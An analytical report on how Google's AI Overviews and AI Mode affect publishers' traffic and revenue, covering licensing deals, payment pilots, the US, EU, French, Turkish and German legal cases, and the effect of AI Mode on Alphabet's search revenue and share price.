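Ziff Davis also wrote down the value of its technology and shopping business by $29.6 million. Its workforce will shrink by 10% by the end of the year. Google may not be the reason for all of those job cuts, since AI now writes more than 90% of the company's software changes.

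Business Insider announced in December that it would cut about a quarter of its staff, while it develops a more expensive subscription and projects built around individual journalists, according to Editor and Publisher's *Business Insider cuts 25% of staff as it restructures around subscriptions* (2026).

### The New York Times: a business built on subscriptions

The New York Times added 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter. Owen (2026), in *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*, puts its total at 13.76 million, including print. It needs to add about 250,000 a quarter to reach its target of 15 million by the end of 2027. Total revenue rose 9.7% to $768.5 million, according to Press.pl's *"The New York Times" w III kwartale zyskał ok. 420 tys. subskrybentów* (2026).

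More than half of that revenue, $421.3 million, came from digital subscriptions, and operating profit rose 16.4% to $121.9 million (久遠 (2026), in *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*). The number of digital subscribers rose 12.4% (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *New York Times adds 420,000 digital subscribers in third quarter*), while average revenue per digital subscriber rose only 1.4%, to $9.93. The Times was therefore growing mainly by adding subscribers, whereas USA Today Co. relied more on earning more from each one.

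The Times is a poor test of whether subscriptions can make up for lost search visits, because its search traffic appears to have grown. The company also sells games and recipes, which give people reasons to subscribe besides the news. A local newspaper or a site about lawns can also sell subscriptions, but it has much less to offer subscribers.

Even the Times had to answer investors' questions about AI. Its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, addressed the risks to the business when the company published its results (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*). If fewer visits lead to fewer new subscriptions, the loss could take years to appear in the accounts because existing subscribers keep paying.

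Profits can also fall at publishers of well-known titles. News Corp's total revenue rose 6% in the same quarter, but profit fell 40% to $18 million in its News Media division, which publishes the New York Post and newspapers in Australia and Britain.

### What Google pays

In a June 2026 policy paper on AI regulation in the United States, Google wrote that it was "exploring" new kinds of partnership, and that it was testing arrangements with sites that help make AI answers fresh and factual. Brooker (2026), in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, describes the paper as a concession to publishers, though Google's own wording is more cautious.

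The arrangements concern grounding rather than training. Google still maintained that training AI models on publicly available web pages is legal and should remain so, but that site owners should be able to refuse. It therefore accepted that some sites might deserve payment for improving its answers, but not that it was obliged to pay them.

Google has nevertheless sought broader rights in its licensing contracts with some publishers, including the right to train on their articles, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026), published that month. Such a contract would protect Google if courts later disagreed with its reading of the law.

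Google's News AI pilot program pays news publishers to help develop features for Google News. PPC Land reported more than 200 participating publishers in the summer, and Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us* (2026) gave the total as 400 publications on 15 October. The two numbers may not be directly comparable, because one publisher can own dozens of publications.

Google's News AI pilot program covers AI-written overviews of articles on publishers' own Google News pages and audio briefings that listeners can customise (石井 (2026), in *Google ニュース「News AI pilot program」世界400以上のメディアに拡大*). Google pays participants to deliver their content and let it use that content to develop such features, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026). Being one of the 400 participants does not by itself mean that a publication earns money when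 its article appears in an AI Overview.

Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that a separate test, the AI contribution pilot, pays publishers when Google judges that their content contributed "significantly" to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini assistant. Participants see their monthly earnings in an extra Search Console panel, which does not explain how Google calculated the amount. They can leave the pilot at any time.

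About 100 publishers were taking part in Google's payment program by late September, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Keys (2026) relays The Information's earnings figures in *Google pays some news publishers as AI-generated results dominate search*. At least one large publication had made more than $1 million. Smaller ones had made around $50,000 to $60,000 since joining, and a few were getting well under $1,000 a month.

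These payments replace the advertising income from few visits. At the gardening magazine's rate of $20 per thousand visits, $55,000 equals the income from 2.75 million visits, and $1,000 a month equals the income from 50,000. A small specialist site might find $55,000 useful, depending on how many months it covers. The $1 million figure is harder to judge without knowing the publication or how long it had been in the pilot. For comparison, People Inc. may earn around $35 million a quarter from Google's visitors.

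Some critics told Digiday the scheme looked like a "legal fig leaf". Google could cite the payments in court or to a regulator as evidence that it already compensates publishers, while keeping the amounts low. Google calls the scheme an early test of how to reward high-quality content, which would also explain the small sums. Its intentions will be easier to judge by whether it publishes a formula and opens the scheme to any qualifying site.

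### Flat fees and payment per use

Most of the large AI licensing deals pay a flat fee. People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, Jon Roberts, described its contract with Meta as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Meta signed seven such multi-year agreements in December 2025, including ones with CNN, Fox News and USA Today. Davies adds that Meta later agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years, and that Condé Nast, the owner of Vogue and The New Yorker, has since signed a deal too.

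Even a large flat fee is small compared with a large publisher's revenue. News Corp took in $2.28 billion in the third quarter, so $50 million a year would add only about half of one percent to its annual revenue. But licensing existing articles costs little, so a much larger share of the fee becomes profit than of the revenue from printing and delivering newspapers.

Microsoft runs a marketplace that pays publishers according to use. Vogel called it "a la carte" and contrasted it with People Inc.'s lump-sum deal with OpenAI, but told investors he was happy with either model, Digiday reported.

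The two models divide the risk differently. Suppose an AI company offers the gardening magazine either $12,000 a year or one cent each time an answer uses one of its articles. The offers are worth the same at 1.2 million uses a year. If people ask few gardening questions and the company uses the articles only 400,000 times, payment per use brings in $4,000. If AI answers become the usual way to get gardening advice and uses rise to three million, it brings in $30,000, while the flat fee stays at $12,000.

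A flat fee is therefore safer for a publisher that has to pay staff, while payment per use offers better protection if AI summaries keep replacing visits. For that reason, Reddit reportedly wants to move from its flat fee to payments based on use. A contract could combine the two, with a guaranteed minimum and extra payments above a certain level of use.

Payment per use also requires both sides to agree on what counts as a use. In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (2026), the journalist Pete Pachal describes a shift away from charging crawlers each time they copy a page. TollBit, whose technology is on more than 7,000 publishers' sites, was an early seller of this "pay per crawl" access. Cloudflare adopted the idea in 2025, but in July 2026 it switched to paying publishers when their content contributes to an answer. Its first partners were Ceramic.ai and You.com, which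 are much smaller than Google or OpenAI.

If publishers charge per crawl, an AI company can pay once for a copy and use it in thousands of answers. Charging per use fixes this but can leave publishers unpaid for useful pages. Pachal cites research by AirOps on more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieves reaches its final answers. Some of the other 85% is probably irrelevant, but some may have provided background for the answers. A study by Ahrefs found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit for background and rarely credits it.

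Pachal argues that AI companies should also pay for having a large library available, since a page that doesn't help with one question may answer the next. Such a fee would be hard to divide. If every page earned the same amount, publishers could make money by producing vast numbers of worthless pages. Paying only for pages that contributed to answers would be payment per use again.

In its pilot, Google decides which contributions are significant, counts them and sets the price. A publisher can use its Search Console data to work out what it earns per appearance, but it can't check whether Google valued its articles fairly against a competitor's.

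Prices in the existing market for web pages are low. Exa, a company that crawls the web and sells the results to AI developers, charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages. The gardening magazine earns $20 from 1,000 visits. Even if it could charge as much as Exa, the magazine would have to sell a page 20 times to replace what it earns from one visit. Roberts objects that such companies "take content from the internet for free and sell it for money". This practice also makes it harder for publishers to charge more for their pages.

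### Why small publishers get little

Small publishers mostly don't get flat-fee deals. Negotiating a contract takes lawyers' time whether it is worth $20,000 or $20 million, so an AI company has good reason to deal with a few large groups. One agreement with People Inc. gives it recipes, health advice, gardening tips and celebrity news, so it has less need for a small gardening site, even one with better advice.

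The market may also be closing to newcomers. Pachal quotes a publishing executive who said at a London meeting that talks with AI companies had all but stopped. Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who tracks newsrooms' use of AI, considers the market for deals with AI model makers effectively closed. Condé Nast's agreement with Meta, reported a month later, shows that a famous publisher can still get a deal. Davies suggests that Meta was interested because its AI assistant, Muse, helps people shop and Condé Nast publishes a lot about products.

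Threats to sue or block crawlers work less well for small publishers. The New York Times spent $3.8 million on generative AI lawsuits in the third quarter, more than many local papers' entire annual budgets. Blocking crawlers is cheaper, but an AI company is more likely to offer to pay for access to People Inc.'s whole collection than to one small site.

Payment per use should suit small publishers better, because a marketplace can offer thousands of sites the same terms without separate negotiations. Davies and Guaglione report that Google's contribution pilot has appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones. Keys says the pilot is for "some larger news publishers", but the monthly payments of under $1,000 that he reports fit Davies and Guaglione's account better. Small publishers are therefore not completely excluded, but the pilot has only about 100 participants,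 compared with the thousands of sites whose pages Google can use, and publishers learned of it when Google approached them.

Small sites that do get in may still earn little. Their pages appear in fewer answers, and Google pays only when it considers the contribution significant. General advice that many sites give in similar words may not meet that standard.

### Subscriptions, events and advertisements for crawlers

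Publishers are also trying to earn more from readers who come to them directly. People Inc. began introducing digital subscriptions in August 2026, Tobitt reported. Subscriptions suit publications that people read regularly. Someone who looks up how long to roast a chicken once is unlikely to pay for a year of recipes, so the sites that depend most on such visitors have the least to gain from subscriptions.

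Publishers that sell subscriptions have to keep AI crawlers from taking their articles without paying. Fiona Spooner, who runs consumer revenue at the Financial Times, said one trial account had tried to open about a million articles in eight hours, using 700,000 different internet addresses. An ordinary paywall, designed to limit how many free articles people read, may not stop such an attempt.

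Apps and email newsletters let publishers reach readers without going through search. Ziff Davis has relaunched the app for RetailMeNot, its discount site, and People Inc. is investing in apps, video series and events. Events can earn money from sponsors and ticket sales, but they cost money to hold, so a dollar of event revenue is likely to bring less profit than a dollar from licensing articles a publisher has already produced.

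Guaglione (2026) reports in *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals* that USA Today Co. is testing article formats that bots can use more easily. The company has also threatened to block Google. The two efforts support each other, because clean, well-organised text is worth more to a buyer that can't get it for free.

Time's text advertisements for AI crawlers would make money from bot visits, but there is little evidence yet that they work, and Time can't make an AI model repeat the message. If AI companies saw the advertisements as manipulation, they could filter them out or trust Time's pages less. Even if the method works, advertisers will want to know how many people saw their message, which AI companies know but Time doesn't.

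## What have courts and other regulators decided?

American courts have so far rejected publishers' claims that Google breaks competition law by using their pages in AI summaries. In 2026 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., dismissed three such lawsuits before trial. European publishers have a better legal basis, because EU law forbids dominant companies from imposing unfair terms. The European Commission was still investigating at the end of October 2026. Turkey has ordered Google to let news sites opt out of AI summaries while staying in search, and British rules require the same.

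### The publishers' antitrust theory

The American lawsuits build on a case that the US government had already won. In August 2024 Mehta found that Google had maintained an illegal monopoly in internet search, in part by paying Apple and other device makers to make it the default search engine, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google said it would appeal. From that finding, the publishers argue as follows:

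1. Google dominates search, so a publisher that wants readers from search engines has nowhere else to go.
2. Google makes the supply of articles for AI answers a condition of appearing properly in search results.
3. Publishers can't afford to refuse, so Google takes without payment what it would otherwise have to buy.
4. Google uses the articles to answer readers' questions itself, which leaves publishers with fewer visitors and less advertising income.

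Penske Media, the publisher of Rolling Stone, Billboard and Variety, centred its case on the second step. It said Google forced publishers to allow AI Overviews of their content if they wanted to stay in its index, according to LexisNexis' *Google defends AI search summaries in Rolling Stone publisher's lawsuit*. The third step is plausible because Google pays for some content, including Reddit's posts.

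The theory is hard to fit into American law because antitrust law allows a monopolist to drive a hard bargain. It forbids companies to gain or protect a monopoly by excluding competitors, and it forbids certain kinds of agreement. The two relevant kinds are reciprocal dealing, in which a company sells you something only if you sell it something in return, and tying, in which it sells you one product only if you also buy another. If Google gave the gardening magazine search visits only in exchange for articles to use in AI answers, that would look like reciprocal dealing.

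### The Arkansas and Mississippi newspapers

Helena World Chronicle, which runs two news websites in Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers, which runs 22 from Mississippi, sued Google in 2023. They wanted to represent every American publisher of written online news that Google had indexed since November 2019. Judge Mehta dismissed the case on 20 March 2026 without deciding whether it could proceed as a class action, so the ruling does not bind the other publishers.

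Mehta gave his reasons in the *Memorandum Opinion* of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in a complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so Mehta did not decide whether AI Overviews had caused the newspapers to lose any readers.

The newspapers first had to show that they were harmed in the market where competition was restricted, as antitrust law requires of any company bringing a claim. They argued that they supplied Google with content or, alternatively, that they bought search visits from it. Mehta rejected both arguments. The money they lost as suppliers was lost in news publishing, not in the search engine market where Google had its monopoly. They also could not show that they were buyers, because they could not point to any agreement to pay Google for visits with money or articles.

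The first of these conclusions is debatable. Mehta accepted that suppliers can sue when the companies they sell to form a cartel to push down prices, and a publisher facing one dominant search engine is in a similar position. The newspapers said they could have bargained for better terms if search engines had competed properly. But the comparison works only if Google buys articles, and Mehta wrote that it generally does not pay to crawl the web. A future plaintiff could cite Google's contract with Reddit and its pilot payments to publishers as evidence that a market for such content exists.

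The newspapers also accused Google of monopolising online news. They calculated its market share as 66% by dividing all visits to Google and YouTube over a year by visits to 215 "news sites", so watching an old music video on YouTube counted as reading news. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful" and added that the count seemed to omit visits through apps, including those of The New York Times and CNN. Even a large share would not have been enough to support the claim, because the newspapers had said that entering the market was relatively easy.

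The tying claim bears most directly on AI summaries. The newspapers first argued that Google tied search visits to the supply of news content. Mehta saw this as a single exchange in which Google, if anyone, was buying the content. The newspapers then named AI Overviews as the second product instead. Google replied that AI Overviews are part of Search, and Mehta agreed. Under the legal test, two products are separate only if enough people want them separately to make it efficient to offer them that way, and he found it hard to imagine separate demand for one type of search result.

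Mehta thought the Gemini chatbot might count as a separate product, but publishers do not buy the chatbot from Google either. AI Mode could have been a stronger candidate for a separate product than AI Overviews, since people usually choose to open it, but Google joined the two more closely in May 2026.

In a footnote, Mehta doubted that the arrangement harmed competition, because Bing and DuckDuckGo can obtain the same articles for their own search and AI products. This reasoning is less convincing for companies that compete with Google mainly in AI. Many news sites block AI companies' crawlers but allow Googlebot because they need visitors from Google's search results, so these companies may have to pay for articles that Google gets for free. The newspapers had not argued that Google's rivals were harmed in this way.

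The newspapers' other claims had less to do with AI summaries. Mehta dismissed their challenge to Google's default-search agreement with Apple because they had not suffered the kind of harm the claim required. They were also too late to challenge Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and DeepMind, because the time limit for damages claims is four years and the most recent purchase was in 2014.

Mehta's order was final, so the newspapers could appeal. They had asked, among other things, for the right to opt out of AI Overviews without losing their place in search results. The British regulator has since required roughly that.

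### Chegg and Penske Media

Chegg, an online education company, sued Google in 2025 over lost traffic and revenue, and Penske sued later that year. Both accused Google of reciprocal dealing. This seemed a better fit than tying, because they did not have to show that Google made publishers buy a second product. Mehta had written in the newspapers' case that the exchange the newspapers described was closer to a sale made on condition that the buyer supply something in return.

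Google's main defence was that there had been no agreement. *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case* (Whitford, 2025) reports Google's argument that reciprocal dealing requires an agreement and that neither company had alleged one. Google later called Penske's lawsuit "legally defective in every way".

On 30 September 2026, Judge Mehta dismissed Chegg's and Penske's antitrust suits over Google's AI Overviews. He wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). He found that the companies had described an "expectation", not an agreement with Google (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*).

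The distinction matters because Google never promised to send readers in return for the pages it copies. Its terms do not even guarantee that a page will appear in search. Publishers could argue that they accept those terms by leaving their sites open, much as people accept a website's conditions by using it, but the terms would still not promise them readers.

According to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, the other claims failed for different reasons. The tying claim failed because the complaint showed neither separate products nor an agreement. The claim that Google tried to monopolise another market failed because the complaint defined that market too vaguely.

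Mehta did not examine the claims under state law. When a federal judge leaves such claims undecided, a company can usually bring them again in state court. The plaintiffs can appeal a final dismissal of the federal claims to the appeals court in Washington, which would decide for itself whether the complaints described a plausible violation.

Judge Mehta issued all three dismissals, and other federal trial judges do not have to follow them. But he knows Google's search business unusually well, so they are likely to take his reasoning seriously.

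*Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026) describes a gap between worries about monopoly abuse and what federal law covers. A publisher can lose readers because of something Google does and still have no antitrust claim, so the rulings are not evidence for Google's account of publishers' traffic.

### How copyright claims differ

Penske based its claim on competition law instead of copyright, an approach CJR described as innovative. The claim concerns the power that lets Google copy on its own terms, rather than the copying itself.

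| | Copyright claim | Competition claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the publisher has to show | Google copied its protected writing without permission | Google used market power in a way that harmed competition |
| Does Google's size matter? | No | Yes |
| Does it help Google to use new wording? | Often | Not much |
| Google's likely defence | Fair use, or the publisher's implied permission | No agreement, or no harm to competition |
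| Damages in the United States | The publisher's losses and Google's related profits, or a set range for each registered work | Three times the publisher's losses |

Copyright protects the way an article is written but not the facts in it. If an AI Overview repeats a gardening magazine's advice to dig out dandelions and reseed the bare patches, the magazine can't claim to own that advice. It has a stronger claim if the overview copies several of its sentences, or if a court treats the copy Google made to produce the answer as an infringement in itself. Google would probably argue that this copy is fair use, which under American law permits some copying without the owner's consent.

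Chegg's and Penske's antitrust claims failed because there was no agreement with Google. That could help a publisher in a copyright case, because Google would have no contract giving it permission. But a court might decide that a publisher gave permission by leaving its pages open. In 2006 a federal court in Nevada ruled against a writer who knew how to keep Google from showing stored copies of his pages but had not done so. The new opt-out could strengthen this defence, because a publisher that has it and doesn't use it may find it harder to argue that Google used its articles against its will.

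A copyright lawsuit can also fail because of how lawyers argue it. CJR cites the 2025 defeat of Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors who sued Meta. Newspapers and magazines are now suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and any rulings may affect Google. But OpenAI, unlike Google, can't defend itself by pointing to decades of search visits sent to publishers.

### The European Commission's investigation

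The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation of Google on 9 December 2025. It is looking at whether Google pays publishers too little for material in its AI summaries, or sets unfair conditions for keeping their content out, according to Sinico's *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries* (2025). SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) adds that the case covers YouTube videos. The Commission also wants to know whether Google puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage by giving itself privileged access to content, which is close to the argument that the American newspapers left out.

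Google responded that the case risked stifling innovation in a market that was more competitive than ever. ChatGPT has indeed become a serious competitor in answering people's questions. But chatbots send publishers very few readers, so their growth has not given publishers another source of search visits.

European law suits the publishers' complaint better than American law does. The EU treaty lists "unfair trading conditions" as one way a company can abuse a dominant position. The Commission need not find an agreement or treat AI Overviews as a separate product, but it must show that Google's terms are unfair, which is a matter of judgement. One possible test is whether publishers would have accepted the same terms if they could have turned to another search engine of similar size.

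The Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's AI opt-out, with replies due by 28 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). If the opt-out lets publishers refuse AI summaries without losing their place in search, it becomes harder to argue that Google forces them to take part, though the question of payment would remain.

Five French publishers' organisations have since complained to the Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode, as Burnod (2026) reported on 30 October in *Google AI Overview*. The five are CPA, FNPS, GESTE, SEPM and SPIIL, and their members include magazines, specialist publications and independent news sites. They submitted evidence from the French launch of AI Overviews on 22 July, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*.

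The French launch could provide useful evidence because publishers can compare their visits before and after a known date. But the complaint came only about three months later, and many people in France are on holiday in August. A comparison with the same months of 2025, or with countries where nothing changed that summer, would be more convincing than a before-and-after figure.

Fines can reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue, Rijo reports. Alphabet took in more than $400 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be over $40 billion. Fines are usually far below the limit. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android contracts, less than 5% of Alphabet's revenue the previous year. An order to change the terms on which Google uses articles could matter more to publishers, who do not receive the fines.

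On 23 July 2026, the European Commission found that Google Search ranks Alphabet's own services, such as shopping comparison and flight search, more favourably than it should (*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026*, 2026). This was a separate case, and the decision did not settle the complaints about AI summaries.

### France and Turkey

French daily newspapers filed a separate complaint with their national competition authority in August, within three weeks of the launch (Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026)). Their trade association wants the authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews. Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026) compares the request to a July ruling against Meta.

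The newspapers have reason to expect regulators to consider their case. EU countries give press publishers a special right over online uses of their articles, and the French authority has already punished Google for how it negotiated over that right. In 2024 the authority fined Google €250 million for breaking earlier promises, in part because Google had used publishers' articles for its Bard chatbot without telling them. Google accepted the facts in a settlement but called the fine disproportionate.

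Turkey acted faster than the European Commission. An interim order of 8 October 2026 requires Google to let news sites leave AI Overviews and AI Mode without leaving search, according to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). It also protects publishers from discrimination and gives them a right to "value-based" terms. If that comes to mean payment, Turkish publishers will have more than British publishers, because British rules do not require Google to pay. The interim order is meant to limit possible harm until the case is finished, so Google could still win.

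### The Munich ruling on false statements

In a ruling reported in June 2026, the German regional court Landgericht München I held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews. The overviews had wrongly linked two local publishers to scams, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

The Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own words, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A search engine can usually defend itself by saying that it only points to what others have published. If a website calls a company a fraud, the company can sue the website. But an AI Overview may combine statements from several pages into an accusation that appears on none of them, which leaves the company with no other author to sue.

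Google has objected to the ruling, and a higher court could disagree with it. If the ruling stands, companies that run other AI answer services could face similar claims in Germany. Google might also show fewer overviews for searches about named people and businesses, where a mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

The ruling does not give publishers a right to be paid. The two publishers in this case complained about damage to their reputations, and any other business could have made the same complaint. But the ruling does support publishers' view that Google now writes answers as well as directing readers to other people's. This is compatible with Mehta's view that AI Overviews are part of Search, because he was considering whether people want the two products separately, while the Munich court was considering who is responsible for the text.

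### USA Today Co.'s lawsuit over advertising

USA Today Co.'s 2023 lawsuit against Google is about advertising sales, not AI summaries. It concerns the software that websites use to offer advertising space and AdX, the exchange where advertisers bid for it. The company says Google used its control of these tools to keep publishers' advertising income down. Google has replied that USA Today Co. used dozens of competing services and that publishers keep most of the money when they use Google's.

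Publishers have done much better in cases about Google's advertising technology than in those about AI. Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026) reported on 2 October, two days after Mehta dismissed the Chegg and Penske claims, that Judge P. Kevin Castel in New York would let juries decide how Google's conduct had harmed major publishers. The US government had already won its own advertising technology case in Virginia. On 16 September, the Department of Justice (2026) announced that the court there had ordered changes to Google's conduct, including closer integration of its products with those of rivals.

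USA Today Co.'s claim is set for trial on 5 April 2027, though the date could move. Google wants to pause the proceedings. USA Today Co. and the Daily Mail oppose a pause and argue that Google's appeal in the government's case won't disrupt theirs, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

USA Today Co. puts its damages at $901 million. American antitrust law triples a successful plaintiff's damages, so the company could receive about $2.7 billion if a jury accepted the whole amount. That is more than its annual revenue and almost three times its debt. A jury could award much less, and appeals could delay any payment for years.

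A large award would help USA Today Co. survive without visitors from Google, which would make it easier for the company to carry out its threat to block Googlebot. The award would not change how Google uses the company's articles in AI summaries.

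## Are AI answers now costing Google money too?

Google earns less from a search in AI Mode than from an ordinary one, and on 28 October 2026 it told investors that this had slowed the growth of its search revenue, which still rose by 12%. AI Mode has cost Google money if people would otherwise have used ordinary search, but Google has gained if they would have asked ChatGPT instead.

The next day, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 13%, their largest one-day fall ever. AI Mode was one reason, but Alphabet had also missed profit forecasts by a wide margin and was spending more cash than it brought in.

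### The results of 28 October

Google's search advertising, which Alphabet reports as "Search & other", took in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*. That was about $6.8 billion more than a year earlier, but growth had been faster in the first half of the year. Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning* puts growth at 19% in the first quarter, and Alphabet's chief executive reported 17% for the second (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

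| Quarter of 2026 | Growth in search revenue | Growth in Alphabet's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19% | 22% |
| Second | 17% | 24% |
| Third | 12% | 25% |

Search revenue was essentially flat between the second and third quarters, as the technology columnist Casey Newton pointed out in *What Google and Reddit's bad days have in common* (2026). The growth rates imply that it rose by about 4% between the same quarters of 2025. If it had kept growing at 17% a year, Google would have taken in about $2.8 billion more.

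The number of searches grew at its fastest annual pace in five years, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026). An analyst on the earnings call asked why revenue growth was slowing when searches were increasing. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, blamed the "lower monetization we're seeing in AI mode", meaning that each search there earns less from advertising. This was one of several reasons, according to Southern's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026).

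Newton recalls, however, that a year earlier Google executives were saying AI Overviews earned about as much as traditional search. Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives that claim some support, since hiding the overviews did not measurably change clicks on ads.

The timing also fits Schindler's explanation, because the third quarter was the first full one after Google linked AI Overviews directly to AI Mode in May. That change would have moved some searches from pages with AI Overviews, which earned as much as search pages had before, to AI Mode, which earned less. But growth of 17% or 19% was unusually fast compared with 14.5% in the third quarter of 2025, so some of the slowdown might have happened anyway.

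### Why an AI answer can earn less

Advertisers on Google Search usually pay when somebody clicks their ad. Google's revenue from a search therefore depends on how many ads it shows, how often people click them and the price of each click.

In an invented example, a shopper searches Google for a cordless lawn mower, and advertisers pay $1 per click. If the ordinary results page shows four advertisements and there is a 5% chance that the shopper clicks one, Google earns an average of five cents from the search. If AI Mode shows one advertisement with the written answer and the chance of a click is 2%, Google earns an average of two cents.

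A written answer has less room for advertisements than a list of links. Google can put several shops' advertisements above the ordinary results without hiding the rest of the page, but four advertisements in a three-paragraph answer would make it hard to read and perhaps hard to trust.

Shoppers also have less reason to click. They used to open several shops' pages to compare mowers, and some of those visits came through advertisements. AI Mode can compare the mowers itself, so a shopper may visit only the shop that sells the mower they choose. Shops lose visits this way, much as publishers do.

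Longer conversations reduce the average further. A shopper may ask which mower suits a small lawn, whether a battery will last long enough, which model is quietest and how to store it in winter before asking where to buy it. If Google counts these as five searches and only the last carries an advertisement, its revenue per search from that shopper falls by four fifths, even if the shopper clicks the same advertisement as before. Some of the rapid growth in searches may come from such follow-up questions, which add little revenue.

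AI Mode might earn less per search than ordinary search even if its format made no difference. Far more companies will pay to reach someone who wants to buy a mower than someone who wonders why moss grows in the shade. If people ask AI Mode questions like the one about moss and keep using ordinary search for shopping, AI Mode will earn less per search on average.

Google may be able to narrow the gap, as it has with Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos. Shorts at first earned less than longer videos, but in October 2025 Google said they were earning more revenue per hour watched in the United States than its traditional video advertising.

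Before the slowdown, the research firm Forrester argued that AI would help Google's advertising business. In its view, Google sells advertisers access to people who are about to make a decision, and AI helps those people decide sooner. An ad shown at that moment could be worth more than one in a list, so Google could show fewer ads and charge more for each. The third-quarter results suggest that higher prices had not yet made up for the lost clicks.

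### How more searches can bring slower growth

The next table uses the invented earnings of five cents for an ordinary search and two cents for one in AI Mode.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searches | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,120 |
| AI Mode searches | 0 | 50 | 250 |
| All searches | 1,000 | 1,150 (+15%) | 1,370 (+19%) |
| Revenue | $50 | $56 (+12%) | $61 (+9%) |

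Searches grow faster in the third year than in the second, but revenue grows more slowly, because most of the additional searches are in AI Mode. The analyst asked Schindler about this pattern.

The table doesn't show whether AI Mode made Google better or worse off. The third year has 200 more AI Mode searches than the second, and they bring in $4. If people would not otherwise have made those searches, Google gains $4. If all 200 replaced ordinary searches, which would have brought in $10, Google loses $6 overall. Google breaks even if 80 of the 200, or 40%, are replacements.

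The real break-even point depends on how much less AI Mode earns, and Google would have to publish that figure and the share of searches that AI Mode replaces. *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?* (Silverio, 2026) points out that Google has released very little data on how AI has affected its search business. The fast growth in searches suggests that many AI Mode questions are new, but follow-up questions make that growth hard to interpret.

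Without AI Mode, some people would have gone to a chatbot instead. A search that moves to ChatGPT earns Google nothing, so even two cents is an improvement. Silverio cites survey results showing that half of American adults now use AI chatbots and a quarter use them every day. She concludes that AI has expanded the search market while shrinking Google's share of it.

NPR's *Can Google win the AI race without killing its cash cow?* (2026) asks whether Google is caught in the "innovator's dilemma", which a successful company faces when a new technology earns less than its existing product. Adopting the technology cuts into a profitable business, but if the company holds back, rivals may take its customers. Google has chosen to adopt AI, and its search revenue may grow more slowly as a result.

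### The record fall in Alphabet's shares

According to Rijo (2026) in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October to close at $283.82, cutting the company's market value by $482 billion. It was their worst day since they began trading in 2004. Newton reports that only Nvidia had ever lost more value in a day, $593 billion in January 2025.

AI had frightened Alphabet's investors before. Silverio recalls that the company's shares fell nearly 8% in February 2023, after Google's Bard chatbot made a mistake in an advertisement, and more than 7% in May 2025, when an Apple executive said that searches in the Safari browser had declined. The second fall came from a fear that people would stop using Google. In October 2026 people were using it more than ever, and investors had to consider whether that use would earn as much as before.

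Newton attributes most of the fall to the cost of Google's AI infrastructure. Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion in 2026 on capital expenses, mainly long-lived assets such as data centres, and had promised to spend more in 2027. At the third-quarter rate, Google Search takes in about $253 billion a year, so the upper limit of the planned spending is roughly four fifths of annual search revenue.

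Free cash flow, the cash left after a company pays its operating and capital expenses, was minus $9 billion. It had also been negative in the second quarter. Alphabet can cover such a gap from savings or by borrowing, but investors were used to a company that produced far more cash than it needed.

Alphabet's profit also fell short, at $2.12 a share when analysts had expected about $3.01, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Net income fell even though revenue rose by a quarter. Alphabet has about 12 billion shares, so its profit was roughly $10 billion lower than expected.

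Slower growth in search revenue can explain only a small part of the profit shortfall. Even if analysts had expected search to keep growing at 17%, the missing revenue would have been $2.8 billion, little more than a quarter of the missing profit. Most of the shortfall must have come from elsewhere, possibly from higher costs or from a change in the value of Alphabet's stakes in other companies, which also counts towards its net income.

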